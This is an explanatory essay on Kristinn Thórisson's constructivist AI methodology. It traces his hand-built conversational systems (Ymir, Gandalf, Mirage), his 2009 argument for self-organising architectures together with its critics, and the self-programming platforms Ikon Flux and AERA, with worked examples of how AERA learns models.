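# Kristinn Thórisson's constructivist AI methodology

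## Ymir and the hand-built systems behind the argument

Constructivist AI methodology is a set of principles for building artificial intelligence that develops most of its own knowledge and structure from a small hand-written start. The Icelandic researcher Kristinn R. Thórisson argued for this approach in 2009, after well over a decade of building AI systems by hand. Much of his argument rests on the limits of those systems.

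Thórisson studied psychology in Iceland and engineering psychology in Florida, then earned his doctorate at the MIT Media Laboratory in 1996. He then worked in industry on interactive creatures for LEGO and conversational shopping assistants for CNET and Buy.com. In 2004 he joined Reykjavik University, where he co-founded the Center for Analysis and Design of Intelligent Agents (CADIA), an AI laboratory that began work in 2005. The lab is still active; University of Iceland's *Friday Coffee at Mýrin* (2026) lists him as one of two speakers on the lab's current projects.

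Thórisson's goal is artificial general intelligence (AGI). In *From Constructionist to Constructivist A.I.* (2009), he uses the term for a system that can study and learn unrelated tasks, facts and situations in surroundings about as complex as the real world. He gives the modest example of a machine that learns to fix cars, do the dishes and cook dinner.

On his university web page, Thórisson contrasts two approaches to AI. In constructionist AI, people build the system by hand, and it learns only within situations and tasks that a programmer has specified. In constructivist AI, the system develops from a "seed specification", modifies its own architecture and learns to act in a wide range of new situations. Both kinds of system can learn, but they differ in who decides what there is to learn and who builds the machinery for learning it.

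This section uses three engineering terms. A cognitive architecture is the design that determines which mental functions a system has and how they interact. A module is a separately written piece of software with defined inputs and outputs. A blackboard is a shared message board where modules post results and read what other modules have posted, so programmers don't need to connect each pair directly.

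### A word with an earlier owner

"Constructivist" comes from the Swiss psychologist Jean Piaget, who held that children build their understanding of the world by acting in it. Thórisson had met Piaget's ideas early in his career. In *Kristinn Thórisson on constructivist AI*, a 2014 interview with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with the safety of advanced AI, he described the connection as "at an abstract level" and a nod to Piaget. He agrees with Piaget that an intelligent system must acquire its knowledge on its own, but he emphasizes methodology, meaning how engineers should build such systems.

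Twenty years earlier, Gary Drescher's MIT thesis, *Made-up minds* (1989), had offered "a constructivist approach to artificial intelligence" that stayed closer to Piaget. Ramstad (1992), in *A Constructive Approach to Artificial Intelligence Reexamined*, reports that Drescher's learning system controlled a simulated robot and gathered information about the causes and effects of actions in its simulated world. The central concept in this tradition is the schema, which *Evolving Cognitive Architectures* (2026) defines as a triple of a context, an action and the result expected from taking that action in that context. A learner adapts by fitting experience into its existing schemas (assimilation) and by changing them when experience does not fit (accommodation).

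Drescher's constructivism concerns how a learner's knowledge forms, while Thórisson's concerns how much of a system its programmers should build. The two can overlap, but a programmer could write Drescher's kind of learner entirely by hand. A 2010 post on the blog Conscious Entities called Thórisson's label "perhaps not an ideal choice of name" because so many fields already had their own constructivism.

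### How Ymir works

Thórisson designed the Ymir architecture for his doctorate. In *Communicative Humanoids*, Thórisson (1996) set out to build a computer character that could talk with a person face to face, using speech, gaze and gesture. This requires a great deal of integration, because people answer a glance within a fraction of a second while they spend several seconds working out what to say, and a convincing character has to do both at once. An earlier pilot system, J.Jr., had handled only the quick reactions. Thórisson found it hard to combine those with slower reasoning, and hard to expand the system at all.

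Thórisson (1999) describes the solution in *A Mind Model for Multimodal Communicative Creatures & Humanoids*. Modules called perceptors each track one thing, such as whether the user is making a sound or has a hand raised. Integrators combine the perceptors' outputs into a broader interpretation, for instance that the user wants to speak. Deciders then request an action when their conditions are met.

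Ymir groups these modules into three layers by speed. Thórisson and Nivel, in *Achieving Artificial General Intelligence Through Peewee Granularity*, a short paper of 2009, give the time each layer has to get from perception to action:

- The Reactive Layer takes about 100 to 400 milliseconds. It handles glances, blinks and other near-reflexes.
- The Process Control Layer takes about 400 to 2,000 milliseconds. It manages the conversation itself, above all whose turn it is to speak.
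- The Content Layer takes two seconds or more. It interprets what the user said and composes a reply.

The 1999 paper sets slightly different boundaries, with content processing starting at about one second. Most modules have fewer than 100 lines of code, and 50 to 80 modules must work together to produce any behaviour a psychologist would recognise as a unit, such as taking a turn in dialogue.

Higher layers can switch modules in the lower ones on and off, so a spoken order like "stop staring" can override an automatic gaze. Instead of moving the face directly, Deciders send requests to an Action Scheduler, which chooses the form each action takes. To signal yes, for example, it usually chooses the spoken word, but it may choose a nod if the user is still talking. Requests from the Reactive Layer go first, and a request that waits too long expires.

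Gandalf was the first character built this way. It appeared as a cartoon face and hand on a monitor and answered questions about a model of the solar system on a larger screen. The user wore a microphone, an eye tracker and a jacket with motion sensors. The system ran on eight networked computers and had a vocabulary of around 100 words. Gandalf had roughly 150 modules, and more than half of them were entries in its library of behaviours.

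The 1999 paper includes a log of an exchange in which a user points at the big screen and asks, "Is that Jupiter?" Within 50 milliseconds of the first word, perceptors had registered the voice and the pointing hand, and 10 milliseconds later an integrator signaled that the user was taking the turn. At 210 milliseconds, a decider made Gandalf give up the turn. The Reactive Layer requested a signal to show this, and it began to appear on Gandalf's face at 440 milliseconds. At 690 milliseconds, Gandalf's eyes moved to the screen in response to a request from the Process Control Layer.

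By then the user had finished, but the speech recogniser had not yet delivered any words. The software took the turn anyway, at 1,310 milliseconds, based on everything except the words. The words arrived at about 1,500 milliseconds, and by 1,860 the Content Layer had parsed them and prepared an answer. Meanwhile, the Process Control Layer filled the gap with a hesitation (a glance aside or an "ahhh") and a turn of the head towards the planet. At 2,390 milliseconds, Gandalf said, "No, that is Saturn."

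The layering kept the conversation going while the slowest component caught up. But every rule in that sequence came from a person. Thórisson had searched the psychological literature on gaze, gesture and turn-taking and turned its findings into modules. Gandalf did not learn. The 1999 paper lists learning among the features still to come, and Thórisson was "relatively optimistic" that Ymir could help explore them.

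Thórisson also writes openly in the thesis about the labour involved. The first character took one to two months to design. At one point the deciders for taking and giving the turn began to flip back and forth, and Gandalf malfunctioned for days until Thórisson built a tool that graphed the state of each module over time, which let him fix the fault in under two hours. Adding one decider, to tell the user when speech had not come through, still took about five days because its trigger conditions needed such tight constraints. He wrote that without the tool or something like it, the module might have been "all but impossible" to construct.

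### Testing Gandalf on people

Thórisson tested the system with twelve volunteers aged 22 to 37. Each talked for seven to ten minutes with each of three characters, Gandalf, Bilbo and Roland, which had different faces and voices. He wanted to know which nonverbal behaviour matters. In one condition, the character only answered questions and carried out commands. In another, it added "envelope feedback", the small signals that regulate a conversation. It turned to the user, looked away briefly when taking the turn, blinked, and gestured while speaking. In the third, it smiled and looked puzzled at the appropriate moments but gave no envelope feedback.

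Envelope feedback did better on most measures. Users made 1.23 contributions for each one by the character, against 1.42 in the other two conditions pooled, and Thórisson had predicted that a lower ratio would indicate more effective dialogue. They rated the character's helpfulness at 3.85 against 3.13. They also rated its understanding of language higher, at 7.25 against 6.67 out of ten, although the conditions differed only in the character's visible behaviour. One volunteer wrote that Roland "seemed totally stoned" when he gave no envelope feedback.

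Thórisson counts six of his eight hypotheses as confirmed, which is generous. Four of the eight predicted no difference between plain answers and answers with smiles, and with twelve people, failing to find a difference proves little. Of the four that predicted an effect, two held and two were significantly reversed, with users hesitating more and talking over the character more when it gave envelope feedback. Thórisson attributes this to the livelier character drawing people into their natural, more complicated way of talking, which Gandalf's perceptors could not follow. This is plausible, since he noticed these users gesturing and looking back and forth more, but he did not design the experiment to test it.

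The test shows that Ymir ran in real time with people who had never seen it, and that timing and gaze are worth the effort of implementing. But all three characters ran on the same architecture, so we cannot use the results to judge how well hand-building compares with other approaches.

### From one character to a method

*Constructionist Design Methodology for Interactive Intelligences* (Thórisson, Benko and colleagues, 2004) turned Ymir's principles into a procedure that other teams could follow, with the LEGO brick as its model. Under the Constructionist Design Methodology (CDM), a team first writes down its goals and some scenarios of what the system should do. It divides the work into five to ten modules, which it can subdivide later, and looks for existing software before writing its own. Then it defines the messages that will pass over the blackboard. This step is central because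 people can write the modules separately once the messages are fixed. The team traces its scenarios through the design on paper, then connects dummy modules that only print what they receive, before building the real ones and tuning them together.

The trial project was Mirage, a ghostly figure that users saw standing in a real room through head-mounted glasses. It could read out the news and name objects the user pointed at. Five students built it in nine weeks, with an estimated two person-months of work. None was an AI major or had built an interactive system on this scale. By the end, every module except speech recognition worked as planned, but people who tried the demonstration had great trouble understanding Mirage's synthetic voice.

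Thórisson and colleagues asked whether Mirage was too simple, and whether difficulty might rise sharply in a more realistic model of a mind. They could not rule this out, but they pointed to larger systems built with earlier variants of the method, and concluded that "there is hardly a system to which the methodology cannot be applied."

Two later projects extended it. In one, Thórisson worked with Honda's US research institute and the company Communicative Machines to develop the Cognitive Map architecture for Honda's humanoid robot, ASIMO. The architecture integrated vision, speech and gesture well enough for the robot to play board games with children. Its modules ranged from a few dozen lines of code to tens of thousands.

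The other, which Thórisson built at CADIA with Gudny Jonsdottir, was an artificial radio-show host that learned when to speak. Their paper *A Granular Architecture for Dynamic Realtime Dialogue* describes the mechanism. When the other person falls silent, one decider sets how long the host waits before speaking, to avoid both interruptions and dead air. A learner module keeps revising the strategy during the conversation and passes it to the decider, which also uses the pitch and other sound patterns of the last 300 milliseconds before the silence. The host adapted quickly to many different speakers, and Thórisson thought it might have been the first system to learn politeness in conversation.

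This is real learning and a clear advance on Gandalf. But people decided that the system should learn waiting time, chose the 300-millisecond window, and wrote the decider that used the result. They also tuned by hand how the modules were spread over three computers.

### Where the systems stopped

According to Thórisson and Nivel, a running Ymir-style system could change how its existing modules behaved and interacted, but it could not add a module with a new function. The radio host could get better at judging a pause, but somebody would have had to write new code for a quite different skill, such as noticing that a guest was upset.

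The other limit was the difficulty of scaling. The CDM was meant to test whether ordinary component-based software development could scale to large AI systems. After a decade of using it, Thórisson concluded that it could, even to systems of millions of lines running on clusters of computers, but that the improvement over standard methods was "at best linear". His own systems had reached a little over 80 modules, most of them a few pages of code, and removing any one broke the whole system. Bugs did more damage as the systems grew. The developers also struggled to understand the patterns of interaction between modules that interacted only occasionally, a problem he describes as growing exponentially with size. Third-party components such as speech recognisers could not be modified, and because modules depended on particular data formats, the designers could make little use of the middleware's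 ability to reroute information on the fly.

In the MIRI interview, Thórisson recalls that however he tweaked and redesigned the CDM, there seemed to be no way to extend it to a system that could handle unforeseen tasks outside the laboratory. He credits his work with Eric Nivel, who was already building software from much smaller pieces, with making him see this.

Thórisson's account of his own systems is quite trustworthy on the first limit, because the people who wrote a program are well placed to know whether it can add modules to itself. The "at best linear" claim is less secure. It sums up ten years of experience rather than a measurement of effort against size, and no second team built the same systems by another method for comparison. Thórisson concedes that discussing only two systems in detail invites the criticism that the trouble was peculiar to them.

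Thórisson's criticism is more credible because he was criticising his own invention, and five years earlier he had seen no limit to it. It is less credible because by 2009 he had a replacement to recommend. His experience is good evidence that a capable group, working with these tools, got stuck at this point. It doesn't show whether a much larger team or a better way of dividing the work would have got further. It also falls well short of showing that nobody could reach general intelligence by hand, and Thórisson needed a general argument to support that claim.

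## The 2009 argument against building minds by hand

Thórisson's general argument concerns the way people develop AI, and he tries to keep it independent of any theory of how minds work. Researchers disagree over whether a mind mainly manipulates symbols, behaves like a dynamical system or consists of many specialised modules. He sets that dispute aside because he thinks the size of a mind, and the dependencies among its functions, cause the same difficulty in every case. He makes his points in different parts of the 2009 paper, but in order they run as follows:

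1. A mind is a large system of unlike parts with dense connections between them. Anyone who studies or builds the parts separately will miss interactions that matter.
2. General intelligence needs transversal functions, such as attention and learning, that reach into every part of the system.
3. Hand-written modules have fixed interfaces, which keep systems small, poorly integrated and inflexible.
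4. Better methods of building by hand bring gains that are at best linear, and general intelligence requires much more than that.

Conclusion: a generally intelligent system must generate its own code and organise its own architecture.

### Unlike parts, densely connected

The first premise comes from Thórisson's earlier work on conversation. *Modeling Multimodal Communication as a Complex System* places face-to-face dialogue, along with economies and ecosystems, in a class he calls heterogeneous, large, densely coupled systems (HeLDs). In 2009 he added the mind as a whole to this class.

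Thórisson describes the coupling between two parts by its density and tightness. Coupling is dense if many variables in each part affect the other, and sparse if only one or a few do. It is tight if a change in one variable produces a nearly one-to-one change in another, and loose if the relationship is only statistical or holds over only part of the range. A HeLD has many components and a significant number of dense couplings. It is therefore hard to understand from a few of its parts, roughly as nobody could work out how a car engine runs from the carburettor and the battery alone.

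Thórisson also gives a computer example. On a grid of 100 by 100 cells, each cell changes its shade according to a few rules about its neighbours. Spirals form and persist for minutes or hours, although no rule mentions spirals. Removing almost any one of the rules stops them from forming. A researcher who modelled all but one of the rules would therefore build a different system, rather than a slightly less accurate version of the same one.

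The example supports the claim that parts can depend on each other in ways that are hard to foresee. It gives less support to the case against hand-building, because people wrote those rules. Thórisson at first drew a nearly opposite practical lesson from HeLDs. In the paper on conversation, he recommended building models out of software modules, which are easier to expand, spread over several processors and share between laboratories. He warned only that a model loses accuracy when loosely coupled modules stand in for tightly coupled parts. The first premise is therefore compatible with building by hand, and the case against it depends on the later premises.

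### Why fixed interfaces are a problem

Thórisson uses "attention" to mean control over which parts of the mind are active and what each of them is doing, which is broader than concentrating on a sight or a sound. A system with this control could detect that it was spending too long on one line of reasoning and move its resources elsewhere. His other examples of transversal functions are abstraction, making analogies across the whole system, and applying knowledge from one domain to another.

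A hand-written module exposes only what its programmer expected other modules to need. The system cannot inspect the module, change what it does or give it new inputs and outputs. If the modules and their connections are fixed in this way, the architecture cannot change with experience, and the system can learn only where its designers provided for learning. Thórisson concludes that such a system cannot apply itself to arbitrary problems.

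Paul Almond made a similar point in a comment on the blog Conscious Entities, calling the connection between two hand-designed subsystems an "ontological bottleneck". Suppose one subsystem models the world and another makes plans. However rich the model becomes, the planner receives only what fits the format a programmer chose for the connection. Another commenter, Lloyd Rice, asked whether this was just a matter of bandwidth and efficient coding. A wider channel would let more through, but it wouldn't help if the format can't express a distinction that the modelling subsystem has learned to make.

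Some researchers also doubt that work on general intelligence should begin with transversal functions. *Cognitive Architectures and Autonomy* (Duch, Tan and Franklin, 2012) collects commentaries on Thórisson and Helgi Helgason's review of AI architectures. In one, Vassilis Cutsuridis objected that the review compared systems on real-time operation, resource management and learning but neglected how they perceive, remember and decide. He compared this to "building a house from the roof down". His own architecture, built from separate modules modelled on the brain, enabled the iCub robot to recognise, locate and grasp several objects.

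In the 2014 MIRI interview, Thórisson explains why he favors the opposite order. He says designers must take all the major functions into account from the outset, because leaving one out may produce a system that behaves quite differently. Cutsuridis's robot shows that modules can cooperate on a demanding task, but it doesn't settle the disagreement, because people dictated the sequence of actions, which left the robot little need to manage its own attention or choose what to learn.

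### How fast does complexity grow?

In the fourth premise, Thórisson compares what hand-building can deliver with what general intelligence requires. His evidence for the first is his decade with the Constructionist Design Methodology. For the second, he points to abilities that animals have and AI systems lacked, including robust performance, many kinds of learning from context, and mental growth from childhood to adulthood. He infers that AI needs "exponentially larger systems". The inference is weak, because a system can also perform badly when it has the wrong parts or learns in the wrong way.

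Some arithmetic that is not in Thórisson's paper illustrates the concern about size. A system of 80 modules, roughly what his own had reached, has 3,160 possible pairs, while a system of 160 has 12,720, about four times as many. If each module can be active or inactive, every additional module doubles the number of possible sets of active modules. That number has 25 digits for 80 modules and 49 digits for 160, so no team could test more than a tiny fraction of these combinations.

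But the calculation greatly overstates the difficulty, because engineers use interfaces so that they can ignore most interactions. A programmer who changes one module normally has to check only the modules that use its output. One of Thórisson's turn-taking systems had around 20 modules with an average of five connections each. If each connection joins two modules, that makes about 50 links out of 190 possible pairs. At the same average, a system of 160 modules would have about 400 links, since the number of links would grow in proportion to the number of modules.

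The economist Herbert Simon called systems of this sort nearly decomposable, meaning that their parts interact ten or a hundred times more within a subsystem than between subsystems. Thórisson expected that a full model of conversation would not quite be "nearly decomposable." The fourth premise depends heavily on how far a mind departs from Simon's pattern, and Thórisson offers no measurement of that.

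Transversal functions are Thórisson's best reason to expect a large departure. The number of links between modules needn't grow rapidly, since a central attention module could have one link to each of the others. The harder problem is that, to direct a module sensibly, the attention module needs information about what that module is doing and how long it will take, which is the kind of detail a good interface hides.

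### What Thórisson concedes

Thórisson starts from the "operating assumption" that general intelligence has a complexity "well beyond the maximum reach of traditional software methodologies", including their future extensions. He draws his conclusion on the condition that "this hypothesis is right" and does not claim to have proved that hand-building must fail.

The argument depends mostly on the assumption that no extension of traditional methods can reach general intelligence. If that is true, it follows almost immediately that developers need other methods, but not that self-organisation is the right one. Thórisson's case for self-organisation relies on the idea that a small team can produce a vastly larger system only if the system does much of the construction itself.

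In Thórisson's approach, people would still write code and divide problems into smaller ones, but they would apply these methods to the principles of growth instead of the finished architecture. He allows in a footnote that a small system could achieve system-wide learning and change its own structure, but says these features would be hard to maintain in a large hand-built one. He is therefore arguing against trying to scale up by hand, and he often qualifies the argument with phrases like "for the foreseeable future".

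### Five requirements

Thórisson names five topics that he thinks research must address. He thinks they are probably not sufficient, and admits there is no obvious recipe for the transition.

The first is temporal grounding. A creature in the world has to act in time, a constraint computer scientists can ignore when they analyse a calculation. Thórisson wants a system to sense external time, estimate how long its own mental operations will take, and relate the two. It could then decide, for instance, whether it can finish a careful plan before a deadline or should act on a rougher one. He suggests tying the software's execution closely to the processor's operation, so that the system can reason about how they relate.

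A system that changes itself also needs feedback loops, both to keep growth from destabilising it and to judge whether a change to a skill was an improvement. Loops through the outside world let a learner compare its predictions with what happened. Thórisson also wants loops through the system's internal processes, which require it to have a model of itself. Peter Hankins, who writes the blog Conscious Entities, asked whether feedback wasn't already a basic feature of every AI system. A commenter there, signed Vicente, raised the harder problem that a system may learn from feedback that it has failed without learning what to add or change. Thórisson's paper gives no procedure for deciding this.

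System-wide pattern matching, which he calls "pan-architectural", is meant to help with it. A learner has limited processing power and meets a practically unlimited range of situations, so it must select which memories and mental processes to use. To select well, it has to recall how it directed its attention in similar situations and which analogies led it to a course of action, as well as the objects it saw. The same ability would let it compare its present state with its state months or years earlier and check that it was growing as intended. Thórisson imagines a specification for that growth which, like DNA, could be small compared with the mature system.

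The fourth requirement is for small "white-box" components, meaning components with visible workings. A system must understand what its parts do before it can rearrange them, and larger, more complicated parts take more intelligence to understand. Programmers write ordinary code in languages designed for human readers, so a system that had to understand that code before it could improve itself would already need much of the intelligence it was supposed to develop. Simple components that each perform one of a few basic functions would reduce the intelligence it needs to start.

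Thórisson prefers "peewee" granularity, with hundreds of thousands of components, each about the size of a small function, though he says he doesn't know whether they must be that small. Smaller components make the search harder because they can be arranged in far more ways. The argument from circularity is still the most persuasive of the five, since it explains why a self-building system should be made of different material from a hand-built one.

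Finally, developers need architecture meta-programming, meaning languages and tools for writing programs that generate and modify architectures. They would also need new design methods and ways to visualise what the system has built, because the resulting designs would be more complex than a microprocessor or the telephone network. Thórisson adds that their task would be easier if one small set of principles could produce every cognitive function, as the cognitive scientist Nicholas Cassimatis had proposed in 2006. But he says that such a principle "has clearly not been found".

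### How the argument changed

The 2009 abstract calls self-generated code and self-organising architectures "the only way" to address the challenge. In *A New Constructivist AI*, Thórisson (2012) again objected that no architecture combined system-wide attention, analogy-making and system-wide learning. But the chapter's longer abstract, on his publications page, more modestly presents self-managed growth as "one way" forward.

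The chapter also defines the designer's job more precisely than the 2009 version, where readers could more easily take "self-organising" to mean that nobody designs anything. People should design the principles, or "seeds", from which a cognitive architecture can grow, rather than design mental functions directly. Thórisson now calls the approach CAIM for short.

By 2017 Thórisson's argument relied less on size. He argued that a single task constrains a design too little. Many objects can roll, including rocks, melons and oranges, but far fewer mechanisms can steer a modern car, because steering has to satisfy many more conditions. Similarly, many designs could play blitz chess, but most would lack whatever lets a person learn other games too. Researchers who start from one task are therefore likely to settle on a design that cannot go beyond it. He wanted them to start from many demands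 at once, such as learning continuously and working with limited time and incomplete knowledge.

He also objected that in hand-built systems the designer decides what the data mean. The designer of a thermostat, for example, chooses temperature as the input and sets its range and the response to it. Thórisson argued that an autonomous system must be able to discover for itself which inputs are relevant to its goals. He accepted that designers would still supply the top-level goals, and that they would protect a core of the system from reprogramming so that they could predict its general behaviour.

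The later argument avoids the doubtful step from poor performance to enormous size, but it has its own gap. Setting a wide range of demands is good advice for anyone who wants a general system, including someone building it by hand. To argue for self-construction, Thórisson also needs the claim that no designer can anticipate the new situations the system will meet. That claim is quite plausible, and it supports his conclusion better than counting components does.

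His confidence in constructivist methods has varied. In the 2014 MIRI interview, he hypothesized that only these methods give researchers "a shot" at true general intelligence. He also classified every existing approach as constructionist, which is contentious for trained neural networks. Thórisson and Minsky (2022), in *The Future of AI Research*, call a constructivist stance "a good starting point".

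### Practice or principle?

In his 2010 post on Conscious Entities, Hankins found Thórisson's criticism of traditional methods persuasive, but asked whether a general intelligence is simply too complicated for people to design with the resources they have, or whether there is some reason nobody could ever assemble one from pre-designed modules. He leaned towards the first answer, reasoning that if a constructivist system succeeded, people could in principle have written its final program by hand.

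He considered one possible answer, that the parts of a mind might need a delicate balance that only a particular sequence of growth can reach. He saw no particular reason to believe this, but he liked it because it would leave room for a form of free will.

Thórisson is inconsistent on this question. His abstract says that hand-building precludes genuine integration "practically and theoretically", but his operating assumption is about what human methods can achieve. He needs only that assumption, because the fact that someone could type out a finished mind line by line does not help an engineer discover what to type.

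The 2009 paper also contains a partial answer to Hankins. Thórisson says that self-organisation must govern a system's continuous operation as well as its early growth. A hand-typed copy of a grown mind would therefore have to keep reorganising itself whenever it met something new. So although Hankins's thought experiment shows that a general intelligence need not have grown from a seed, it may still need the ability to grow.

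### Is self-organisation a theory of integration?

A comment signed Paul Bello was much harsher than Hankins's post. Bello argued that anyone aiming at human-level AI must specify the modules and provide a theory of how they integrate. He wrote that researchers in artificial general intelligence usually offered something on the modules, but only "some bogus story about self-organization" on their integration. He recommended Polyscheme, a cognitive architecture that he and others had been developing for five to eight years, but admitted that it was nowhere near a complete theory.

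This criticism of the 2009 paper is largely correct. Thórisson explains why integration is necessary and lists properties that might make it possible, but he doesn't say how a self-organising system would arrive at a well-integrated design instead of a useless one. He concedes that the science of self-organisation is young and that its results in computing have been mostly theoretical.

Thórisson does not reply directly on the page. His nearest answer came before the comment, in his remark about Cassimatis, whose papers Bello cites in support of Polyscheme. Thórisson had considered the proposal that a small common set of principles could integrate every function, and judged that nobody had found such principles. Each side thus points out that the other has no complete theory. Bello at least had a design that other researchers could inspect, and to match it, Thórisson needed a working system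 whose growth followed stated rules.

### The seed is hand-written too

A further objection is that both kinds of AI mix human design with learning and differ only in the proportions. A constructivist system begins with a seed that people write. Wang and Goertzel, in their *Introduction* to the book that contains the 2012 chapter, describe Thórisson's architectures as growing from seeds "provided by the designer". Hand-built systems can also learn, as the radio host did when it adjusted its pauses.

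Thórisson accepts the facts behind the objection. In the MIRI interview he says that "without a seed there can be no growth", and that programmers supply the top-level goals. He still maintains that there are at least two kinds of methodology. The change he made in 2012 best supports this, because writing rules by which a system can develop new functions is a different job from writing the functions. The radio host learned when to speak, but it could not develop new functions. A system that regularly did so would differ importantly from the radio host, even if people had written its initial code.

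But many systems could fall between those two cases, and the seed's content can limit what a system learns. Thórisson writes in a summary of his 2020 work on "seed-programmed" learning that such a learner could in principle handle any phenomenon, provided that the seed refers to the observable variables from the start. New phenomena must also overlap with something the system already knows or can observe. These conditions are reasonable, but they leave the designer with considerable influence over what the system can discover.

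The objection therefore weakens the claim that only one of two separate kinds of AI can succeed, but the practical difference between them remains. To judge how constructivist a system is, we need to know what its designers put into the seed and which of its later abilities they had not built in.

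## Ikon Flux and AERA, systems built to program themselves

Eric Nivel started developing Ikon Flux, a platform for self-programming systems, in 1998, long before Thórisson published his argument against hand-building. A system built on it ran the stage of a Paris theatre production in 2005. A later architecture, AERA, is the main test of the constructivist methodology.

In their 2009 paper *Self-Programming*, Nivel and Thórisson explain the aim with a Mars rover. If an alien waved its tentacles in front of the cameras, people on Earth would probably notice, but the rover would carry on with its mission until engineers uploaded new software. Nivel and Thórisson wanted a machine that could write the new software itself.

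They therefore define autonomy as self-programming, which has two parts. The system keeps producing, changing and removing its own programs through its normal operation (operational closure). It also steers these changes towards its goals, using models of its own programs and of the world (semantic closure). The hand-written seed includes drives, models and examples of behaviour.

### How Ikon Flux works

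Ikon Flux consists of a programming language and an executive, the fixed software that runs programs in that language. Programs, data and goals share one memory, which spans a cluster of PCs. Each program contains a pattern and instructions for what to produce when something in memory matches the pattern. The programs run in parallel and are stateless, meaning they keep no private record of what they did before.

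Because the programs are objects in memory, one program can match another and write a new one in response. The executive also records each function that runs, with the time and resources it used, so programs can react to the system's activity as well as to the outside world.

Each object has three control values. Resilience sets how long it lasts, intensity sets whether other programs can use it as input, and activation sets whether it can run as a program. A program that finds a match can write new code and change these values on other objects.

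The values partly depend on how much an object has contributed to reaching a goal. Nivel and Thórisson illustrate this with Pavlov's dog. If a bell regularly comes before meat, and meat relieves hunger, a learning program could detect the sequence and write a new program that responds to the bell directly. Ikon Flux has no built-in planner, attention mechanism or long-term memory, so programmers must build these from small programs, or the system must develop them itself.

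### Why the parts are so small

The 2009 argument for small, readable components was that a system must understand its parts before it can rearrange them. Nivel and Thórisson explain that to work out what an ordinary compiled program does, another program would have to check its machine code against a formal model of the hardware, the operating system and the libraries, and nobody has such a model. Ikon Flux instead builds programs from 64-byte fragments, and each program explicitly specifies what the executive will do when it runs.

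In their paper on "peewee" granularity, Thórisson and Nivel also argue from timing. A system can control a process precisely only if it can intervene in steps smaller and faster than the process. They suggest that a system's parts may have to run for no more than a few processor cycles, because the shortest cognitive responses take about 250 to 500 milliseconds. This doesn't follow, because a two-gigahertz processor completes 500 million cycles in 250 milliseconds, enough to run 500 parts in a row even if each takes a million cycles.

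Their argument from uniformity is better. A growing system needs models of itself at many levels, from single instructions to whole skills, and its designers can't write a separate kind of model for each level because they don't know in advance what the levels will be. If the whole system is built from a few simple kinds of element, the same methods can describe and rewrite it at every level. This is a good reason to use uniform parts, but it doesn't show how small they have to be.

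### Loki on stage

Loki ran on Ikon Flux 1.6. It controlled the stage machinery for J. M. Musial's production of *Roma Amor*, which premiered at the Cité des Sciences et de l'Industrie in Paris. Loki adjusted its reactions during rehearsals, with input from the director, and ran without supervision during live shows. It operated for 20 days in total and contained about 300,000 objects on average.

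Nivel and Thórisson conclude that people can implement the theory behind Ikon Flux, that the resulting systems can adapt in real time, and that they can be reliable enough for a production lasting several weeks. The reliability claim is fairly convincing, because a live show needs its stage control to work. The adaptation claim is harder to assess, because they did no formal evaluation, citing limited time and money, and they give no example of a program that Loki wrote or of what Loki did better as a result.

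They acknowledge that Loki could not rewrite a significant part of its starting code, including its drives and the programs that looked for larger structures forming among the small ones. Its analogy-making programs were hand-coded. Nobody knew how to make high-level structures form in a general and dependable way, and the network between the PCs severely limited how much the system could handle. Yet in the peewee paper of the same year, Thórisson and Nivel wrote that Ikon Flux systems show "deep learning of new skills" (they did not mean neural networks). Loki's record is too thin to support that claim.

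### What an AERA system starts with

The next system, the Autocatalytic Endogenous Reflective Architecture (AERA), came out of HUMANOBS, a European project on humanoids that learn social and communicative skills by observation. *Bounded Recursive Self-Improvement* (Nivel, Thórisson and colleagues, 2013) describes the architecture. AERA is autocatalytic because its components create and replace other components, endogenous because its behaviour comes from its own operation and goals rather than from an outside operator, and reflective because it can inspect its own structure.

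AERA's programming language is Replicode. According to OpenAERA's *Frequently Asked Questions*, on the AERA project's website, Replicode represents a thing by what anyone can do with it and what the system can predict about it. It also treats the system's own actions as knowledge that the system can reason about.

The seed contains drives, which are permanent goals such as "keep operating successfully". A system cannot observe such success directly, so programmers also write a few top-level models that connect each drive to something observable, such as a reward from the owner. The seed may also contain basic commands and models of what they do.

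AERA stores everything it observes in memory as a fact, with a time interval and a likelihood between 0 and 1. It needs the time interval to handle facts that hold only for a while, and predictions and goals with deadlines.

### How models predict and plan

A model in AERA has a left side and a right side, roughly a cause and its effect. When a fact matches the left side, the model predicts the right side. When a goal matches the right side, the model turns the left side into a subgoal. AERA can therefore use the same model to predict and to plan.

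The models form chains. In the HUMANOBS experiments, the agent learned that to move an object it should grab the object and then move the hand holding it. It reached the commands "grab" and "move hand" by working backwards from the goal of having a cube in a new place, and it could predict where the cube would end up by working forwards from those commands. One model can also set a condition on another, for instance that moving the hand moves the cube only if the hand is holding it.

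AERA scores each model by its record:

reliability = correct predictions ÷ (all predictions + 1)

A model that has been right in 9 cases out of 10 has a reliability of 9/11, or about 0.82, but one that has been right in its only case has a reliability of 1/2, so new models start with less influence. AERA multiplies the reliabilities of the models in a chain. Three models at 0.82 give a likelihood of about 0.55, and a long chain has a low likelihood unless every model in it is reliable.

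If it has time, the system simulates the consequences of a subgoal before committing to it. It drops the subgoal if pursuing it would cause a more valuable goal to fail, or if another subgoal is a better way to reach the same end.

### Where new models come from

AERA learns from surprises by creating a new model when a goal succeeds without any model having predicted it, or when a prediction fails. For each goal and prediction, a small program collects facts until the deadline. If the result is a surprise, the program sets aside the facts that existing models already use and tries each remaining one as the possible cause. It replaces specific values with variables and looks for a simple linear relationship between any numbers.

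The guiding rule is "time precedence indicates causality", which Nivel and colleagues admit is closer to guessing than to proving. The rule can mistake a warning sign for a cause. A falling barometer comes before a storm, so a model that links them may predict well, but a system that used the model to plan would try to prevent storms by pushing the needle up. It would discover the mistake only by acting on it. Nivel and colleagues acknowledge that AERA has difficulty with hidden causes.

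To illustrate how a model develops, they use the example of a system that needs a bus to Reykjavik University. It begins with a model in which any bus goes there, whatever its colour, line number or licence plate. It then observes four yellow buses. Two number 19s with different plates go to the university, while a number 14 and a number 15 do not.

After the first success, the system records that exact bus, including its plate, as a condition under which the model works. The other number 19 differs only in its plate, so the system adds a broader condition that covers any yellow 19. It uses the failures to build a warning against the particular number 14, then a broader one against yellow buses. The broader warning would also rule out the 19s, so the system adds another model that makes an exception for them.

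When the system next has to reach the university, it works backwards from the goal and looks for a yellow bus with the number 19. It ignores the plate, which the broader condition treats as irrelevant. The original model requires a plate, so it cannot predict that the trip will succeed. The trip's unpredicted success leads to a simpler model that contains only the colour and the number and can replace four models.

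The example also shows how the data limit what AERA learns. Every bus was yellow, so AERA keeps colour as a condition even though it never distinguished successes from failures. AERA could drop that condition only after observing a number 19 bus of another colour reach the university.

### How AERA drops models and divides its time

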